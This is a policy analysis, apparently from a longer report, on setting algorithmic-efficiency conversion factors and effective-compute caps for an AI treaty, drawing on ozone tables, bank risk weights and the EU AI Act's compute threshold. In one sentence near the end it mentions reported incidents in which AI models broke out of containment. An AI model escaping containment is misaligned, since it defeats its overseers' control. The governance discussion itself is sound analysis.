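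Simple mistakes can last for years too. The IPCC accidentally left several gases out of its 2007 table and had to issue a correction. OzonAction notes that the 1998 ozone assessment misreported methyl bromide's ODP as 0.57 instead of 0.37. EPA's *TRI National Analysis*, in a version archived in January 2017, still listed methyl bromide at 0.7, which the treaty had replaced with 0.6 twenty years earlier. That 17% difference is larger than the margin by which the example run stays under its cap. A regime would need a single official copy of its table, with a version number that every report and permit had to include.

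### How often to revise

Four-year reviews are frequent enough for chemicals, because their properties never change and estimates of those properties change slowly. Methane's 100-year GWP rose by an average of under 2% a year between 1996 and 2013. AI methods improve far faster. If a shared factor should triple every year but isn't revised for four years, it will be too low by a factor of 81. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites Heim and Koessler's suggestion that regulators revise compute thresholds as often as "every couple of months".

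A large panel could not revise the factors six times a year, because its members have other jobs and would have to collect evidence, write a draft and answer reviewers each time. Hundreds of experts contribute to the ozone assessment and its review, according to NOAA, the US agency that employs one of the assessment's leaders. Such a panel could perhaps revise a short table annually, if the table were limited to techniques in use near the cap. A panel is also better suited to an itemised table than to a single factor for the state of the art, because the single factor goes out of date faster.

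Revising the factors faster is not always better. If the ozone treaty had followed each assessment, methyl bromide's ozone depletion potential would have fallen from 0.6 to 0.37 and then risen to 0.66, close to the 0.6 that the members had kept. Training runs also take months to prepare, and a developer that has bought chips for a run needs to know that its factor will not change partway through.

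One way to avoid this instability is to change a factor only when the panel's new range excludes the old value. An official value of 2 would stay if the new range were 1.6 to 2.6. But the true factor could then be 2.6, which would put the example run over the cap. The rule is reasonable for smaller runs but too lax for runs near the cap, where the council might prefer more frequent changes.

The panel could instead set its review schedule by how quickly each part of the system changes. It could review the reference recipe, the tests and the combination rule every two or three years, and meet briefly each year to update factors with new evidence. If a new technique appeared between meetings, the secretariat could set a provisional factor that applied until the panel made a permanent decision. The panel would lose some independence, because the secretariat's staff would choose the initial values.

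### Who sits on the panel

The ozone panel can find experts who do not work for the companies it affects. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) lists four co-chairs, from NOAA, NASA, the University of Cambridge and the University of Rwanda, none of which sells refrigerants. But China would probably object to an AI panel that, like this one, drew half its co-chairs from US government agencies.

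Members of an AI panel would be harder to choose. Scientists in universities and public institutes can judge whether an experiment was fair, but few have run one that used close to 10^24 FLOP. Most of the people who have done so work for AI developers, and many own shares in them.

Panel members who work for an AI company have a reason to want low factors for its methods and high ones for its competitors' methods. Members from other companies might therefore resist an implausibly low factor for a technique that belongs to one company. But when every large developer uses a technique, they all gain from a low factor, so appointing people from several companies doesn't help balance the panel. The techniques that matter most for the cap are probably ones that every large developer uses.

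Company employees could change the panel's recommendation without having a majority. Suppose the panel recommends the median of its members' estimates, and five independent members think the data factor should be 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4 and 2.6. The median is 2.3, which prohibits the run. If four members from AI companies join and all say 1.6, the median falls to 2.1, which allows it. The four could all be honest, since they may be remembering the experiments in which the technique worked badly.

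Requiring members to disclose their jobs and shareholdings would help outsiders judge the result, but would not change the vote. Barring members from voting on their own employer's techniques would address the conflict of interest over methods that one company owns, but not over those that all of them use. Letting developers' employees submit evidence, answer questions and comment on drafts, while only members with no financial interest make the recommendation, would be safer. The ozone treaty's separate panel on technology and economics suggests another arrangement, in which company engineers could sit on a panel that advises on what developers can realistically measure and report, while a different panel recommends the factors.

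The treaty's parties would still have to find enough independent panel members. They could pay universities for their researchers' time and let them use the secretariat's chips, so that people outside companies also learned about large runs. They could also appoint former AI company employees who had sold their shares and agreed not to return for a few years. If AI companies still paid far more than universities, the agreement not to return would put off many good candidates.

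Policy views can bias panel members, as money can. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, wants strict limits on AI, and its estimate of annual efficiency gains is the highest that experts have published for such purposes. Scientists also tend to defend methods they invented. A panel needs people who disagree about how to measure efficiency, and its report should record any disagreement they cannot resolve. A wide published range is more useful to the council than a narrow one that members reached by bargaining.

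### Evidence that nobody has published

Burkholder and colleagues give a published source or a method for each entry in their table, so readers can trace where each ODP came from. An AI panel that relied on published work would miss many of the methods used in the largest models and see a biased sample of the rest. Developers would have no reason to publish an experiment showing that their data technique had a factor of 2.6 when a factor of 1.6 would let them train a larger model.

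Asking developers to submit unpublished results does not solve this if they choose which ones to send. A company that had tested a technique ten times could submit only the three tests with the smallest gains, without falsifying any numbers. The treaty would have to require the complete record of tests, including failures, and inspectors would need to compare it with the company's chip logs.

Panel members would then see trade secrets and go back to jobs elsewhere in the field. The risk is smaller with permanent staff, whom the organisation can supervise and forbid to take outside work. The secretariat could reduce it by having its own staff study the code and giving the panel only the performance curves, under a label such as "technique 7". Members could check the fit and ask for more runs at other sizes, but they could not tell whether the staff had implemented the technique properly. The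 quality of the implementation can matter as much as the technique itself.

A few members with special clearance could inspect the code and vouch for the tests to their colleagues. The council would still have to vote on a factor when most of its members, and all of the public, could not examine the evidence. States might accept that for a few techniques. If most of the factors near the cap depended on secret evidence, the panel would lose its main advantage over a secretariat, which is that outsiders can check its reasoning.

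## Developers report their own factors and auditors check them

A treaty could let each developer measure the conversion factor for its own training method and require auditors to check the result. The developer's employees know the most about a method it invented and has not published.

In the running example, the developer would follow a prescribed protocol to train small models with both the reference recipe and its own complete recipe. Suppose it finds that its recipe needs a third as much compute as the reference recipe. It would file a factor of 3 with the supporting records. It could then start the run, because 3×10^24 × 3 = 9×10^24 effective FLOP is under the cap. Auditors would inspect the code and logs, repeat a sample of the experiments and test the finished model.

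A factor measured this way fits the recipe that the developer will use. It also avoids multiplying separate factors for architecture and data, which tends to overstate the combined gain. The developer doesn't have to wait for a panel to meet, and its competitors never see its methods. The developer already does much of the work, too. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that developers test how a new recipe scales about two to six weeks before the main run begins.

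A developer gains by reporting a low factor, because the largest raw run it may carry out is the cap divided by that factor. A factor of 3 allows 3.3×10^24 FLOP, and a factor of 2.4 allows 4.2×10^24. Reporting a factor one-fifth lower therefore gives the developer a quarter more compute.

### Making a low report unprofitable

Measuring a factor involves many choices on which honest researchers differ, such as how long to spend tuning each recipe. A developer that makes each of these choices in its own favour can get a much lower factor without falsifying anything.

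Under-reporting stops being profitable when

p × F > G

where p is the probability that the developer is caught and punished, F is the cost of the penalty and G is what the developer gains from the larger run. Suppose the extra compute is worth $100 million. If p is 50%, the penalty has to exceed $200 million. If p is 10%, it has to exceed $1 billion.

The lower probability is easy to reach because auditors must succeed at several steps. If they examine half of all runs, notice the error in half of those cases and can prove it was deliberate in 40% of the cases they notice, p is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10%. A larger penalty can compensate only up to a point, since a company cannot pay more than it owns.

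Fines for dishonesty would do little to deter a developer that files a low factor within the measurement's uncertainty. If the evidence puts the factor for the data technique in the example between 1.6 and 2.6, a developer can file 1.6 and defend it. Combined with the architecture factor of 1.5, filing 1.6 allows a run of 4.2×10^24 raw FLOP, while filing 2.6 would allow 2.6×10^24. No auditor could show that the developer had lied, so p is close to zero.

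One response is to make developers report the highest factor in their measured range. They would then have a reason to run more experiments, because lowering the top of the range would allow them a larger training run. Another is to penalise developers for any factor that later proves too low, whatever the reason. Auditors would no longer have to prove intent, but the rule would also penalise some honest developers who were unlucky.

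If a treaty leaves penalties to the developer's own government, that government may want the larger run as much as the developer does and could settle for a small fine. A penalty in compute would be harder to soften. If the data technique's true factor is 2.6 and the developer filed 2, the example run used 1.17×10^25 effective FLOP, which is 1.7×10^24 more than the cap. With a 50% chance of detection, the regime would have to cut the developer's next cap by more than 3.4×10^24 to make the excess unattractive. This assumes that the developer plans another run and values later compute as much as current compute, which is doubtful in a race.

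### How companies have used effective compute

Anthropic has measured effective compute for its own purposes, with much less at stake than in an international regime. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even partway through training. The company aimed to design the tests to give warning with a sixfold safety buffer before the level it was worried about. Because the buffer was larger than the interval between tests, training could continue during testing.

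The buffer also gave some protection against measurement errors. If Anthropic measured a fourfold increase that was really sixfold, the model could have used up the whole buffer between two tests. The company could therefore underestimate growth in effective compute by up to a third before the scheme failed. A treaty could include a similar margin by setting its cap below the level states consider dangerous. But Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine its size.

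Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the fourfold trigger. The company planned to measure effective compute during pre-training on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science. It had no comparable measure for later fine-tuning and better prompting, so it required a full assessment once six months of those improvements had accumulated. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* cites both criteria in describing the safety testing of Claude Opus 4.1.

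Anthropic chose the datasets, set the weights, decided when to measure, took the measurement and decided how to respond to the result. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the company had promised to check the trigger only "routinely", when it could have committed to a full assessment at least every six months. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy questioned this reading in the comments. A low estimate of effective compute would at most have postponed some safety tests, so Anthropic had only a modest incentive to produce one. A developer near a treaty cap would have far more to gain from the same discretion.

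Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer includes the compute trigger. It requires the company to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The policy still uses algorithmic efficiency in an example that helps explain what counts as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. In that example, a ninefold "effective scaleup" would become about 81-fold over the same period if the rate of progress doubled. Anthropic revised the threshold for dramatic acceleration in July 2026 and says it has proven difficult to put into practice.

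*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says the new reports are valuable for transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting. It also argues that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. That is a fair defence of a voluntary policy, but it does not help a treaty much, because the states bound by a cap need developers to honour their commitments even when doing so is inconvenient.

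In March 2026, companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI met the European Commission to discuss predicting risks. According to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*, one proposal would have each company estimate when its future models might exceed the highest level of risk its existing models have reached. The Commission was also considering combining forecasts of compute, algorithmic efficiency and data availability from across the industry.

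A combined forecast could help a treaty organisation set a factor that all runs share, and no single company would have much influence over an average. The companies can also be frank as long as the forecast doesn't affect what they may train. If a council used it to lower the cap, every company would have a reason to predict slow progress. Erben and colleagues raise the related concern that developers may choose what to disclose, and when, to influence the next adjustment of a compute threshold.

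### What auditors can check

Auditors have two main ways to estimate the raw compute of a declared run. They can start from the hardware and multiply the number of chips by their rated speed, the time they ran and the share of the rated speed they achieved. Or they can start from the model, since training an ordinary Transformer takes about six operations per parameter for each *token* (a word or fragment of a word) in the training data.

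Suppose the example model has 50 billion parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens. The second method gives 6 × 5×10^10 × 10^13 = 3×10^24 FLOP. If the developer used 2,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations a second, and ran them at 40% of that speed, training should have taken about 43 days. If it took 90 days, an auditor would have reason to ask why.

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both figures. They warn that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and they treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence that something is wrong. These tolerances are too wide for a run near the cap. If the developer's true raw compute were twice what it declared, the run would count as 1.8×10^25 effective FLOP instead of 9×10^24.

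Comparing the two estimates also cannot expose a developer that falsifies both consistently, because all the inputs come from the developer, so auditors need information from someone else. Electricity use gives a separate estimate of how long the chips were working. Cloud companies, which rent out chips, keep billing and performance data that show how much compute a customer could have used. Erben and colleagues point out that these data give only an upper bound, that a determined developer could split a run among several cloud companies, and that some developers and cloud companies are closely integrated.

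*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a stricter method, a registry of everything that all of a data centre's chips have done. Inspectors would check the registry partly by rerunning some of the declared work in a data centre that all sides trusted. The operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a prohibited run. Scher and Thiergart expect most verification methods to need years of research before they can be used, and they consider progress in algorithms one of the core difficulties.

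An efficiency factor is harder to verify than a raw FLOP count. The count describes a run that took place and left evidence in chips, bills and electricity meters. The factor compares that run with a hypothetical one in which the reference recipe reaches the same performance. In the example, the hypothetical run would take 9×10^24 raw FLOP, three times as much as the run under audit. Erben and colleagues call experiments on algorithmic efficiency at the scale of the largest models prohibitively expensive, and ask whether regulators could at least have their own resources for targeted ablations.

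Auditors can repeat the small experiments behind the factor. Suppose the developer files 20 and has misreported two of them. If auditors choose five at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the two is

1 − (18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18 × 15/17 × 14/16) ≈ 45%

Five experiments of 10^22 FLOP each would take 1,000 of the example's chips about 35 hours, so repeating more of them is feasible. A discrepancy still needs interpretation, because two honest attempts at the same experiment rarely give exactly the same result.

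Repeating the reported experiments doesn't reveal results that the developer left out. Chip accounting helps find the larger omitted experiments but is poorly suited to the smallest. An experiment of 10^19 FLOP takes one of the example's chips about seven hours, while the main run takes two million chip-hours. People who worked on the recipe may be a better source. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claims, and Erben and colleagues also want protected channels for employees.

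The treaty organisation could remove one source of error by training the reference recipe itself and publishing the curve. Developers would then measure only their own recipes, and none could lower its factor by giving the reference recipe unusually good settings.

Auditors can also check a factor by testing the finished model. Erben and colleagues mention evaluations in which a developer predicts its model's test results before training, to show whether it understands what it is building. A filed factor would imply such a prediction. A developer that files a factor of 3 for a run of 3×10^24 FLOP is claiming that the model will perform like a reference model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP. If it performs like one trained with 1.35×10^25 FLOP, either the factor was really 4.5 or the developer used 50% more compute than it declared.

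Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This check suits an effective cap better than a raw one. Under a raw cap, such a model may be legal because its developer had better methods. Auditors enforcing an effective cap don't need to know whether the developer had better methods or underreported its compute, since either would put the run over the limit.

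The check may be inaccurate because auditors would have to extrapolate the reference curve to the performance of a model above the cap, and developers can design or prompt models to do badly on a test. It also happens only after training, when a prohibited model would already exist, so the treaty would have to say whether the developer must delete the model, hand it over or just pay a fine.

### Banks that calculate their own risk weights

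Bank regulators have let banks calculate their own conversion factors for years. A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Riskier loans require more capital. To work out how much, the bank multiplies each loan by a conversion factor called a *risk weight* and adds up the results.

The Basel Committee, in which banking supervisors from many countries agree on common standards, publishes a standard set of weights. It has also allowed banks to calculate weights with their own models if their supervisors approve. The argument for this is similar to the one for self-reported factors, because a bank knows more about its borrowers than a standard table can include. Like developers, banks are also tempted to report favorable numbers. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans, and the rules require capital of 8% of the weighted total.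 At a standard weight of 80%, it needs $6.4 billion. If its own model gives 40%, it needs only $3.2 billion, or can lend twice as much with the same capital.

The committee tested how consistent the models were by having banks assess the same hypothetical portfolios. Banks normally hold different loans, so a difference in their average weights may reflect a real difference in risk. When the borrowers are identical, the difference has to come from the models or from how supervisors apply the rules. The committee found large differences, but these could have arisen without cheating, because governments and large companies seldom default and a bank has few cases from which to estimate the risk.

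Under an AI treaty, the council could run the same exercise by giving every developer the same public recipe and asking for its factor. If the answers ranged from 1.6 to 2.6, the council would know that self-reported factors were not comparable, without any developer revealing a secret. The exercise would also identify developers whose figures were always low. But developers might measure the public recipe more carefully than their own recipes, so a good result would be weak evidence that they report their own factors honestly.

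The Basel Committee kept the models and limited how much a bank could gain from them. Under its *output floor*, a bank's weighted total cannot fall below 72.5% of its total under the standard weights. The bank in the example has a standard total of $80 billion, so it must use at least $58 billion even though its model gives $40 billion. The floor applies to the bank's whole portfolio, so a model can still give some loans very low weights.

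### A floor under self-reported factors

An AI regime could likewise forbid a developer from using a combined factor below 72.5% of the one in the official conversion table. The next table applies this rule to the example run of 3×10^24 raw FLOP. In the last row, the data technique is not yet listed in the official table, so it gets the default factor of 3.

| Factor in the official table | Factor the developer reports | Factor it must use | Effective compute of the example run | Largest raw run allowed |
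|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 9×10^24 | 3.3×10^24 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 7.2×10^24 | 4.2×10^24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.18 | 6.5×10^24 | 4.6×10^24 |
| 4.5 | 3 | 3.26 | 9.8×10^24 | 3.1×10^24 |

Without a floor, a developer that reported 1.5 could carry out a raw run of 6.7×10^24 FLOP. The floor reduces this to 4.6×10^24, which is 38% more than the official factor allows. The developer cannot gain more than that by reporting a lower figure, so the penalty needed to deter it is also limited. In the last row, the default alone would prohibit an honest developer's run, but the developer's own measurement brings it just under the cap.

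A floor of 72.5% is still generous for a cap meant to prevent dangerous models. If the official factor of 3 is correct and a developer reports 1.5, its largest permitted run actually uses 1.38×10^25 effective FLOP. The council could assume that everyone will report at the floor and lower the cap to 7.25×10^24, but that would put honest developers at a disadvantage. A higher floor, such as 90%, would reduce the problem, but it would also remove most of the reason for letting developers measure their own factors.

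The floor could also penalize honest developers. Multiplying separate factors can give about three times the real combined gain, so if the official table multiplies its entries, an honest developer may measure a factor far below the floor and have to use one that is too high. The floor would work better if the secretariat based the official figure on its own tests of complete recipes.

The floor also doesn't protect against a major invention that the table has missed. Suppose the unlisted data technique's true factor is 8. The developer could still report a combined factor of 3, use the floor of 3.26 and declare 9.8×10^24 effective FLOP, when the true figure was 3.6×10^25. Because the floor only limits how far a developer can depart from the table, the secretariat or the panel would still have to keep the table accurate, though self-reporting would reduce their work.

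### Who the auditors work for

An auditor that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. Anthropic's 2026 policy addresses this with rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, the individual reviewers must have no close personal ties to its staff, and the team's income and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, has to approve them.

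These reviews have a narrower scope than an audit of factors would need. The policy requires a review only when a report covers a model that has reached Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for one. Reviewers normally see the full report and publish their disagreements, but may not reveal details such as the model's architecture, cost or size. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were sound. For a self-reported factor, a review of that kind would confirm that the developer filed the right experiments on time, but not that the factor was correct.

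Outside audits have also gained political support. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that ignores an auditor's finding risks little more than embarrassment.

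The open letter that Uuk summarised in November 2026 goes further on both sides of the deterrence condition. It asks the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about compute, and it asks the European Commission to follow up its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. More checking makes detection more likely, and a credible threat of removal increases the penalty a company can expect if it is caught.

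A treaty organisation could make auditors less dependent on developers by collecting a fee from every developer near the cap and assigning the auditors itself. It could also rotate auditors among developers so that no audit firm came to rely on one client. But the auditors would still come from the same small pool of experts as the secretariat and the panel, and many experts in that pool have ties to the developers.

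## How existing AI laws revise their compute thresholds

No law uses conversion factors for AI training, but some contain raw compute thresholds that officials can revise as methods improve. Lowering such a threshold has the same effect as raising a conversion factor that applies to all training runs, so these laws offer some evidence of how officials use the power to revise such numbers. The European Union's AI Act is the fullest example. Its threshold dates from 2023, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, is legally required to keep it current. By the summer of 2026 the Commission had not changed the threshold, although several governments and outside experts wanted it to do so.

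### The EU threshold and the duty to amend it

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer may still train and sell the model, so the threshold is not a cap. The threshold applies to raw compute, so using better methods does not bring a developer closer to it.

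The third paragraph of *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the Commission to amend the threshold in light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", when necessary for it to reflect the state of the art. The article sets no date and does not define "necessary".

Other parts of the Act are stricter about timing. The Commission must review its list of high-risk uses of AI every year (European Commission, 2025). A 2026 amendment on how the Act overlaps with product-safety laws, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, requires the Commission to adopt new rules by 2 August 2027. The Act sets no such deadline for updating the compute threshold, and the Commission's guidelines describe this duty as a power, stating that the Commission "is empowered" to adjust the threshold.

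### How a delegated act changes the number

The Commission would make the change through a *delegated act*, a measure by which it can alter certain details of a law without a new law. The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission consults experts whom each member state has designated.
2. It adopts the act and immediately notifies the European Parliament and the Council, in which ministers from the national governments vote.
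3. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object. Either can extend this period by another three months.
4. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect. It can take effect sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

If the Parliament or the Council objects to a change, the threshold stays at 10^25. Either body can also withdraw the Commission's power to amend the threshold at any time, although acts already in force would stay valid. Otherwise the power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either body opposes the renewal.

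The procedure is fairly quick. If efficiency improves by 3× a year, it improves by about 1.7× during the longest possible objection period, and a regulator could allow for that when setting the threshold. But the procedure only starts once the Commission has decided to act, and the Commission can take as long as it likes to decide.

The European Commission moved faster on a different threshold, the 10^23 FLOP that it treats as a sign that a model is general-purpose. This figure appears only in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission opened a consultation on the guidelines in April 2025, changed the proposed figure after deciding that some of its reference models were unrepresentative, and published the result in July. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.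 However, the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so the figure has practical force. A treaty organisation might similarly find it easier to revise its guidance on applying a factor than the factor itself.

### Contesting the classification of one model

A developer that thinks the threshold is unfair to its model does not have to wait for a delegated act. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The guidelines expect developers to estimate their compute before the main training run, because they have to reserve the chips by then. In the notification, the developer gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how it made the estimate.

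The developer may use the notification to argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The obvious argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones despite the compute that went into it. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the developer, which must offer well-supported arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption of systemic risk. It strongly advises developers to describe the model's architecture, data processing and training techniques, and to include actual or forecast benchmark results. A treaty secretariat would need much the same evidence to set a conversion factor.

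The Commission does not accept promises of safeguards as arguments, because in its view a model with safeguards still poses risks that the developer must manage. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission sends the developer a draft decision, hears its views and gives it access to the file. The developer's obligations apply in the meantime. The Commission can later reverse a decision to accept the arguments if the facts change substantially or turn out to have been misleading.

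Erben and colleagues point out that a developer may struggle to make its case before training, when there is no model to test, although it could compare the design with existing models. This is tolerable under the Act because an error lasting a few months means some paperwork and testing for the developer. Under a cap, the developer could not train the model until somebody decided the question, and it would have only forecasts to rely on.

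A successful rebuttal works like a conversion factor below 1 for a single model. The Act also has a rough equivalent of a factor above 1, because the Commission can *designate* a model that used less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The developer may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

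The two corrections are not equally reliable. A developer with an inefficient model above the threshold must notify the Commission and has every reason to send evidence, while one with a very efficient model below it has no duty or incentive to do either. According to the guidelines, only the 10^25 threshold and a related one for modified models currently trigger notification. The Commission therefore has to find the efficient model itself, perhaps after its release. A treaty that copied this arrangement would correct factors that were too high much more often than factors that were too low, when a regime meant to prevent dangerous models should do the opposite.

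### Whether the threshold should go down or up

Lowering a threshold as methods improve keeps it tied to the same level of capability, but Heim and Koessler also give a reason to raise it. As efficiency rises and chips get cheaper, more small developers pass any given threshold. The rules then burden companies with fewer resources, and the regulator has more companies to supervise. Cheaper chips probably explain most of this effect, since a better algorithm does not reduce the price of 10^25 operations.

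The direction depends on whether the law is meant to track a fixed level of capability or the moving frontier. Write L for the original threshold, g for the yearly gain in efficiency and c for the yearly growth in the raw compute of the largest runs. After t years, the threshold should be

L / g^t for a fixed capability

L × c^t for the moving frontier

The efficiency gain, g, cancels out of the second formula if developers use the same methods. The effective compute of the leading models grows by a factor of c × g each year, but a developer trying to match them also gets g times as much out of every operation, so it needs only c times as much raw compute.

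Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If this growth continued and efficiency improved by the estimated 3× a year, the effect of a 10^25 FLOP threshold from late 2023 would have changed as follows by April 2026, two and a half years later.

| Purpose of the threshold | Threshold after two and a half years |
|---|---|
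| Track a fixed capability | 6.4×10^23 FLOP |
| Nobody revises it | 10^25 FLOP |
| Track the moving frontier | 3.2×10^26 to 5.6×10^26 FLOP |

The two purposes lead to thresholds that differ by a factor of 500 or more. The choice of purpose matters much more than uncertainty about g, since raising g from 3× to 6× a year would lower the fixed-capability threshold by a further factor of only about 6.

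The AI Act mostly defines its target relative to the most advanced models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what these models can do, and the Commission's guidelines confirm that this level is not fixed. On that reading, the compute threshold should have risen. It is then slightly odd that Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to amend the threshold, because improvements shared by all developers do not change the right level for a threshold based on the most advanced models. Improvements do matter if they lead the top developers to use less compute, or if some developers have much better methods than others. No single threshold can account for such differences between developers, which call for separate conversion factors.

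### An adjustment framework for the EU

Erben, Heim and colleagues offer the most detailed advice on revising the EU threshold, although their study does not represent the Commission's position. They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 would catch many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They also recommend adjusting it over time to cover roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

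The framework has three main objectives. The threshold should capture the models that use the most compute, remain suitable until the next review, and produce no more assessments than the regulator's staff can handle. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and reviews are six months apart, the regulator has to leave room for compute to roughly double between reviews. At that rate, the proposed tenfold increase covers only about a year and a half of growth.

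The regulator should raise the threshold if evaluations keep showing that the models above it are low-risk. Training runs usually take two to six months, so the regulator should publish a non-binding range for future thresholds to help developers plan, and avoid changing the threshold partway through a run except in an emergency. When smaller runs begin to produce capabilities that once required the largest ones, Erben and colleagues would rely on other rules first and lower the threshold only as a last resort. Lowering it could bring in many old models, which the regulator might have to exclude by date.

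This last recommendation makes sense for a law that directs scrutiny to new models, but not for a treaty meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach, because such a treaty has to stop that capability from spreading to smaller runs.

The framework also assumes that training compute is growing faster than efficiency, although Erben and colleagues stress that the measurements are uncertain. They warn that the threshold might have to be lowered if efficiency began to grow faster than compute. That may already have happened, because Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that efficiency grows 6× a year, while compute grows four- to fivefold. Erben and colleagues think it would be more damaging if developers stopped training larger models and instead improved existing ones with post-training that uses little compute. Capability would then rise while the FLOP count barely moved, and no choice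 of threshold would work. An effective-compute regime could in principle handle this with a high conversion factor for post-training, but that factor has the least evidence behind it.

Erben and colleagues compare three ways to adjust the threshold. It could follow the largest known training run automatically, for example by staying a factor of ten below it. This needs little judgement, but it leaves developers unsure of the next value and may miss improvements in efficiency. Officials could instead review the threshold on fixed dates, which is more predictable but may be too slow. Finally, a permanent body could assess the threshold continuously and build up expertise that an occasional committee would lack. Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer this third option, and they also suggest formal reviews twice a year. An emergency procedure could supplement any of the three. They add that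 a year earlier they would probably have given different advice, which is a good reason to review the threshold often and a reason not to write their framework into a treaty that is hard to amend.

### What the Commission has done

France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

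By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models looked likely to pass the threshold within months. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes the dispute as an early test of whether the Act can keep up with the market. In July 2026, EU legislators amended other parts of the Act but not Article 51. The consolidated text from that month still sets the threshold at 10^25, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it since.

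The delay mattered more from 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Forecasts by Erben and colleagues of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP, covering three dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007. Even with 25 models, the unit would have fewer than one and a half people per model. This is a practical reason to raise the threshold, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous the models are. If a treaty organisation raised its cap because it was short of staff, it would permit more powerful models without having enough people to supervise them.

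The Act also has an independent scientific panel, with 60 members according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. They were appointed in June 2026. By November, the panel had contributed questions to the Commission's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which models broke out of containment. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as topics discussed at the panel's 23 November meeting, but not the compute threshold.

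The panel could still review the threshold, because its members may propose topics for future work. But neither Article 51 nor Article 97 requires the Commission to ask the panel before changing the threshold, or to respond if the panel recommends a change. The panel's formal alerts concern individual models. Reviewing a threshold or conversion factor is less urgent than investigating an incident, so a panel with both jobs will probably tend to put off the review. A treaty could prevent this by making a separate group responsible for the conversion factors or reserving certain meetings for them.

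### Thresholds in the United States

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the US government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests, as Heim and Koessler describe. It made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for updating the threshold. A single official can change a number much faster than the EU's institutions can, but the Secretary's power depended on the order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended both the threshold and the power to update it.

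California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, provides for periodic review of its definitions, including the one containing its compute threshold. This avoids some of the uncertainty in the EU's duty, because the threshold must be reviewed even if nobody has complained about it. But the definitions are part of the statute, so the legislature can ignore a recommendation to change the threshold.

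### The effect of leaving out a deadline

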